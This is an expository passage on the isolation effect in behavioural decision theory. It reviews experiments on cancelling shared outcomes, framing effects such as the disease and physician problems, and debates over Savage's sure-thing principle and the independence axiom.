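If everyone had canceled the shared tickets, the percentages in each row would have been equal apart from chance. Instead, they rose by 10 points between the low and high prizes in the first row, and by 28 points between the middle and high prizes in the second. Both changes are statistically significant. With the middle prize, every ticket in the safer urn has the same value, so the urn guarantees $40 or $50. The low figure of 50% in the second row may reflect the certainty effect.

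These results show that people don't always cancel what the options share, even when they can see the overlap. A change of 10 points is still compatible with most participants ignoring the shared tickets, and the layout of the tickets had a much larger influence than the shared prize.

In another version of the first pair of urns, the experimenters grouped tickets with the same prize together, which hid part of the overlap. 62% chose the riskier urn when the shared prize was $2, but only 11% did when it was $98. This reversal is a form of the Allais paradox. When the shared tickets had their own column, the percentage choosing the riskier urn rose by 10 points as the shared prize went from $2 to $98, instead of falling by 51. Weber (2007), in *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, similarly found that splitting up the outcomes eliminated the paradox.

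An even simpler choice also depended on the layout. One urn held 18 tickets worth $96 each, one worth $14 and one worth $12. The other held 17 worth $96 each, one worth $90 and two worth $12 each. Removing the tickets they share leaves $96 and $14 in the first urn and $90 and $12 in the second, so the first is better. But 81% chose the second. When Birnbaum and colleagues split the tickets into matching columns, only 12% chose it.

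We would expect this if people cancel only what the layout presents as a separate, matching part. It also fits the contrast between Problem 4 and the two-stage game. However, splitting may instead affect choices because listing a prize in two places can give it more weight than listing it once. Birnbaum's own model explains the results along these lines, without cancellation. We can't tell from the ticket experiments how much each process contributes.

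Cancellation has some support in choices without risk. Around 1990, the psychologists David Houston and Steven Sherman and their colleagues gave people pairs of options described by good and bad features. People were more satisfied with their choice when the good features were unique to each option and the bad ones were shared than when the reverse was true. This suggests that they paid more attention to the features that distinguished the options. The shared features may still have had some influence, so the result doesn't establish complete cancellation.

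### Paying for one choice at random

Many experiments on risky choice depend on something like the isolation effect to produce valid results. Researchers often want dozens of choices from each participant, but paying for all of them would let earlier winnings influence later decisions, so they commonly pick one choice at random at the end and pay only for that one.

Paying participants for one randomly chosen question turns the whole experiment into a two-stage gamble. Suppose a participant makes 20 choices, one of them between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $40. That choice has a 1 in 20 chance of counting, so over the whole experiment it is between a 5% chance of $30 and a 4% chance of $40, with the other 19 choices deciding the payment the rest of the time. A participant who thought about it this way might take the $40 gamble, as many people do when both chances are low. The researcher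 would then wrongly conclude that they preferred an 80% chance of $40 to a sure $30. This problem doesn't arise if participants treat each question as if it were the only one.

*Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment* (Wilcox, 2024) describes mixed results from tests of this assumption. Brown and Healy (2018) found no evidence against it when each choice appeared on its own screen. Baltussen and colleagues (2012) showed that it can fail when each task is itself a game with several stages. Two other groups found violations even with simple choices on separate screens, but Brown and Healy attribute most such findings to how the experiments presented the choices. The assumption thus seems fairly safe for simple gambles shown one at a time, though researchers still disagree about it.

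Wilcox tested the related assumption that a participant's last choice doesn't affect the next one. He gave 204 people 100 choices each between pairs of gambles. Twelve pairs appeared twice, once after a pair in which most people would prefer the riskier gamble and once after a pair in which most would prefer the safer one. Having just chosen a risky gamble made no significant difference to the next choice. The result helps researchers who analyze long series of choices, but it doesn't show whether people would have answered differently if they had faced only one question.

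Random payment is a poor way to test the two-stage game because it adds another shared stage and relies on people ignoring it. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer avoided the problem by giving each participant just one choice for real money. This produced little data, because most of the people who faced the earlier risk were eliminated before they could make the choice.

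## How is it related to framing effects, and is it a mistake?

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) treated the isolation effect as one of several framing effects, in which a different description of the same options changes people's preferences. They used the two-stage game as an example of framing chance events, which they called contingencies. The neglected bonus is an example of framing outcomes, where the description moves the reference point. The 1981 paper doesn't include the bonus problems, but Tversky and Kahneman put a new pair of them under that heading in 1986. They also described the framing of acts, in which people make decisions separately although they could combine them.

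All of these effects violate invariance, the requirement that equivalent descriptions of a choice lead to the same preference.

### Framing the chance events

The 1981 experiment repeated the two-stage game in dollars, and one participant in ten, selected at random, played for real money. The experimenters drew a ball from a bag in front of the participants and paid the winners immediately.

| Choice | Respondents | Took the $30 option | Took the $45 option |
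|---|---|---|---|
| $30 for certain, or an 80% chance of $45 | 77 | 78% | 22% |
| The same, after a first stage that ends the game 75% of the time | 85 | 74% | 26% |
| A 25% chance of $30, or a 20% chance of $45 | 81 | 42% | 58% |

Like other random payment schemes, paying one participant in ten adds a shared stage of its own, which most respondents apparently ignored too.

According to the 1981 paper, each question went to a different group, but according to the 1986 paper, the same people answered all three in order. The questions had different numbers of respondents, which fits separate groups better.

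Another 205 people each answered all three questions, without payment and in varying orders. About 76% chose the same prize in the first two questions, but only 49% did so in the last two, the two-stage game and its one-step version, which offer identical chances. About 48% would have matched on those two even if their answers were unrelated, given how many people chose each option overall. Of the 104 people who switched, 83 took the $30 in the two-stage game and the $45 in the one-step version, as the isolation effect predicts. These answers show that individuals contradict themselves, which the 1979 results could not establish.

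Tversky and Kahneman also proposed a rule for when people set a shared event aside. Every option must give the same outcome if the event happens, and the description must state the other probabilities on the assumption that it has not happened. The rule partly fills a gap in the 1979 theory, which did not specify whether people cancel a shared stage before or after multiplying the probabilities.

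The shared event doesn't have to come first in time. In one problem, a disease threatened lives only if a particular virus carried it, and the chance of that was 10%. If it did, one program would lead to 75 deaths for certain and the other to an 80% chance of 100 deaths. People responded the same way as when the virus was certain to be present, and most found the sure loss worse. When the question gave overall chances instead, most preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100.

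Expertise does not prevent the effect. In 1986 Tversky and Kahneman reported the choices of 72 physicians at a meeting of the California Medical Association. The physicians were choosing for a 40-year-old man with a tumor who would die within a month without treatment.

| Case | Moderate treatment | Radical treatment | Chose moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 years of life for certain | 80% chance of 30 years | 65% |
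| 2 | 25% chance of 18 years | 20% chance of 30 years | 32% |
| 3: the tumor has a 25% chance of being treatable | If treatable, 18 years for certain | If treatable, 80% chance of 30 years | 68% |

Cases 2 and 3 give the patient the same chances. Yet 56% of the physicians who chose the radical treatment in Case 2 switched to the moderate one in Case 3. A group of 180 college students showed essentially the same pattern.

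Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein found a similar effect with a hypothetical vaccine that cut the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine more when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally likely virus strains with identical symptoms than when it was described as working in half of all cases. The risk from the other strain is the same with or without the vaccine, so people can ignore it and see the protection as complete. Insurance that covers fire but not flood can seem more attractive for the same reason.

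In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky describe an agent offering half-price earthquake insurance that pays only if the earthquake happens on an odd day of the month. They expected most people to dislike this policy, even though it fully covers odd-day earthquakes. They gave no data, but if they were right, full coverage under a stated condition is not enough to make a policy appealing. People probably also need to see the covered event as a separate hazard.

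### Framing the outcomes

In the best-known framing problem, experts expect a disease to kill 600 people, and respondents choose between two programs. One group of 152 people read that the first program would save 200, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first program. Another 155 people read that 400 would die under the first program, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the first program, although its outcome was the same in both versions, with 200 people saved and 400 dead.

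In the disease problem, as in the bonus problems, people avoided risk with gains and sought it with losses. But the disease problem has no shared payment for them to ignore. Its wording sets the reference point directly, so respondents count from 600 deaths when they read "saved" and from none when they read "die." The disease problem is therefore evidence that reference points matter, but not that people discard what the options share.

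Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people leave other money out of a decision because they usually keep a "minimal account", which includes only the direct consequences of an act. For a gamble, this account includes the money won or lost but not the person's other assets or the results of earlier gambles.

But people sometimes count a shared loss. Of 183 people, 88% said they would still pay $10 to see a play after losing a $10 bill on the way in. Of 200 others, only 46% said they would buy a replacement after losing a $10 ticket. In both cases the $10 is gone whether or not they see the play. People seem to ignore the lost bill because it has nothing to do with the play, but add the lost ticket to the play's cost. Racegoers may also be counting the day's losses when they bet on a long shot in the last race to win the money back.

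### Failing to combine two decisions

To illustrate the framing of acts, Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to look at two decisions together and then choose one option in each:

- a sure gain of $240 (chosen by 84%) or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000 (16%)
- a sure loss of $750 (chosen by 13%) or a 75% chance of losing $1,000 (87%).

The most common combination, the sure gain with the risky loss, attracted 73% of respondents. Only 3% chose the risky gain with the sure loss. Adding up the amounts gives:

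- sure gain and risky loss: a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760
- risky gain and sure loss: a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750.

The unpopular combination is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When 86 other people saw the totals, all of them chose it. The error persisted with real money. In a version with amounts one-fiftieth as large, where one participant in ten played for money, 60% of 126 people chose the worse combination.

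This resembles the isolation effect because people treat each decision on its own. But here they ignore the other decision, whose result depends on their own choice, while in the two-stage game they ignore a stage that is the same whatever they choose. The error is also easier to identify here, because one combination of choices is better in every respect.

### Which answers conflict?

In the two-stage game, most people obey the independence axiom, since adding the first stage barely changes their choices. But they choose differently in the one-step version, which offers the same chances.

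In 1986, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people follow the axiom when they can easily see how it applies, and often break it otherwise. They found the same with the rule against choosing a plainly worse option. All 88 respondents picked the better of two lotteries when they could compare the payoffs color by color. The experimenters then merged colors that paid the same amount. This left the worse lottery with two winning colors and one losing color, and the better lottery with one winning color and two losing ones. In this version, 58% of 124 people chose the worse lottery.

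This makes it harder to defend the certainty effect by rejecting the independence axiom. Someone who consistently rejected the axiom could take the $30 when it was certain, but should then take the $45 option in both the two-stage and one-step versions. Few of the 205 people who answered all three questions chose this way.

| $30 certain | Two-stage game | One-step version | People | Consistent with |
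|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $30 | $45 | 65 | Neither requirement across all three |
| $45 | $45 | $45 | 52 | The independence axiom and invariance |
| $30 | $30 | $30 | 22 | The independence axiom and invariance |
| $30 | $45 | $45 | 20 | Invariance only |
| Any other pattern | | | 46 | |

The 65 people in the first row could become consistent by changing either their one-step answer or their two-stage answer. The debate over the axiom is largely about which answer they should change.

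### The case for and against ignoring shared outcomes

The statistician Leonard Savage defended ignoring shared outcomes in 1954, calling the rule the sure-thing principle. His example was a businessman who would buy a property whether the Republicans or the Democrats won the next election, and so decides to buy without waiting for the result. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, point out that this example involves only one pair of options, while the principle compares two pairs. They suggest a horse race instead, where one bet pays $100 if horse A wins and another pays $100 if horse B wins. If both bets also start paying $100 when horse C wins, a person's preference between them should stay the same.

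The argument also applies to the one-step gamble, which can be treated as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. The $45 option wins on tickets 1 to 20 and the $30 option wins on tickets 1 to 25. Tickets 26 to 100 pay nothing either way, so the choice matters only if one of the first 25 is drawn. In that case, the $30 option pays for certain and the $45 option has an 80% chance of paying. Someone who prefers the sure $30 should therefore choose the $30 option here too, and change their usual one-step answer of $45.

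Savage himself gave inconsistent answers when Allais presented him with similar problems. He later changed one answer and said he had "corrected an error" (quoted in Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022, *When Choices Are Mistakes*).

Allais thought that people could reasonably care about a gamble as a whole. Certainty may be worth giving up some expected winnings for, but someone who will probably win nothing with either option might as well try for the larger prize. In this view, tickets 26 to 100 matter because they make both options risky, which justifies taking the sure $30 in the first question and the $45 option in the one-step version. This argument defends the certainty effect but not the isolation effect, because the two-stage game carries the same 75% risk and a person who reasons this way should take the $45 option there too.

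One could argue that regret makes the isolation effect reasonable. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that if feelings like regret count as consequences, some choices that seem equivalent are not. But the two-stage effect was just as strong when both versions gave equal opportunities for regret, so this defense can apply only to some cases.

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, questioned the authority of the axioms more generally. He argued that people construct their preferences, and that an expected-utility analysis is only an argument, which may or may not be convincing, that compares a decision to a gamble in a game of chance. The comparison should be most convincing for the two-stage game, which is a game of chance, and less so for a business venture or a medical treatment.

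Simplifying a choice also saves effort. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that this can justify using the first description that comes to mind, since looking for others takes work. In the two-stage game, choosing the $30 option loses only $1.50 on average, because it is worth $7.50 and the $45 option is worth $9. But in the physicians' third case, the moderate treatment gives an average of 4.5 years of life and the radical one gives 6, a difference too large to ignore just to avoid a quick multiplication.

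### Do people change their minds?

If people correct their choices after seeing the inconsistency, that is some evidence that they regard it as a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked 110 participants, mostly students, which general rules they wanted to follow, using colored circles to show the rules. Any rule a participant selected could then determine a real choice for them. Of the participants, 83% selected the independence axiom, while only 14% selected a rule that required the opposite.

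Three-quarters of the people who selected the axiom then broke it when choosing between gambles. After seeing the conflict, they changed their choices to fit the axiom in 34% of 96 cases, dropped the axiom in 16%, and left the inconsistency unresolved in 47%.

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the changed gambles as corrected mistakes. However, people who had selected the opposite rule also changed their gambles to fit it in 24% of 29 cases, and the overall pattern of revisions did not differ significantly between the two rules. In an online version with 500 people, gambles were changed to fit the selected rule in 31% of cases for both rules. Some people apparently adjust their choices to fit any rule they have accepted. The large difference in how many people selected each rule is better evidence than the revisions that the axiom appeals to people.

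Arguments can also move people in either direction. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky found that few people changed their answers after reading an argument against them. Experimenters later repeated the test with 147 people at the University of Osnabrück, using real payments. Of the 60 people who had broken the sure-thing principle, 32 obeyed it after reading Savage's argument for it. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 broke it after reading Allais's argument against it, so the overall share who broke it stayed at about 41%.

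These experiments concern the independence axiom. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) studied a question closer to the isolation effect, whether people want equivalent descriptions to produce the same choice. They gave Cornell students hypothetical retirement investments in several formats, including two-stage gambles and their one-step equivalents. The students then saw pairs of their answers side by side and could change either, both or neither.

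Among the 237 students who attended two sessions, inconsistencies between formats fell from 22.4% of possible cases to 8.4%. The students revised 46% of the inconsistent pairs they saw but only 1.9% of the consistent ones, so they weren't changing answers just because they were asked. Being asked may still have suggested to them that the answers should match. Benjamin and colleagues found no sign that the revisions made people more or less cautious on average, so the results don't favor either description.

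In one comparison, many students continued to choose differently when they saw only their current choice than when they also saw events that could have happened earlier but had not. This suggests that some people want their history to matter even after thinking about it.

Kahneman and Tversky report that respondents who saw their conflicting answers to the disease problem were usually puzzled. They still wanted to avoid risk when the question described lives saved and to take it when the question described lives lost, but they also wanted to be consistent. The theater problem was easier to resolve, and comparing its two versions led people to ignore the loss common to both. People were more willing to replace a lost ticket if they had first considered losing the cash, while considering the lost ticket first did not change their answers about the cash.

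### Restating a choice in final outcomes

People could avoid these inconsistencies by working out the final outcomes before they choose. They would multiply the probabilities of successive stages, add any bonus to each option and combine decisions they face together. Equivalent descriptions would then become identical. It would also reveal options that are plainly worse, as in the paired decisions.

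When neither option is plainly better, restating the choice doesn't show which preference to keep. Multiplying the probabilities of the two-stage game produces the one-step version, in which most people take the $45 option. Using Savage's tickets turns the one-step version back into a conditional choice, in which most people would take the $30. Someone who always used the same method would be consistent, but the two methods can lead to opposite choices. Tversky and Kahneman thought it was not obvious which preference to abandon in either the two-stage game or the disease problem.

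It is also unclear how much a final outcome should include. Business students learn to think in terms of total assets, but Kahneman and Tversky observed that this is easier to recommend than to do, because people naturally think in gains and losses. In health policy, an official could count deaths from one disease, from all diseases or from every cause, and none of these is the obvious total. Ranking options by their average results would also guarantee consistency, but it would not allow people to be cautious with money. Kahneman and Tversky recommended describing an important decision in several ways to see whether the preference changes.

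Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people ask "What will I feel then?" instead of "What do I want now?" when making a choice. The answer can still depend on how the choice is described, since a person who thinks about their total wealth may be less upset by an occasional loss.
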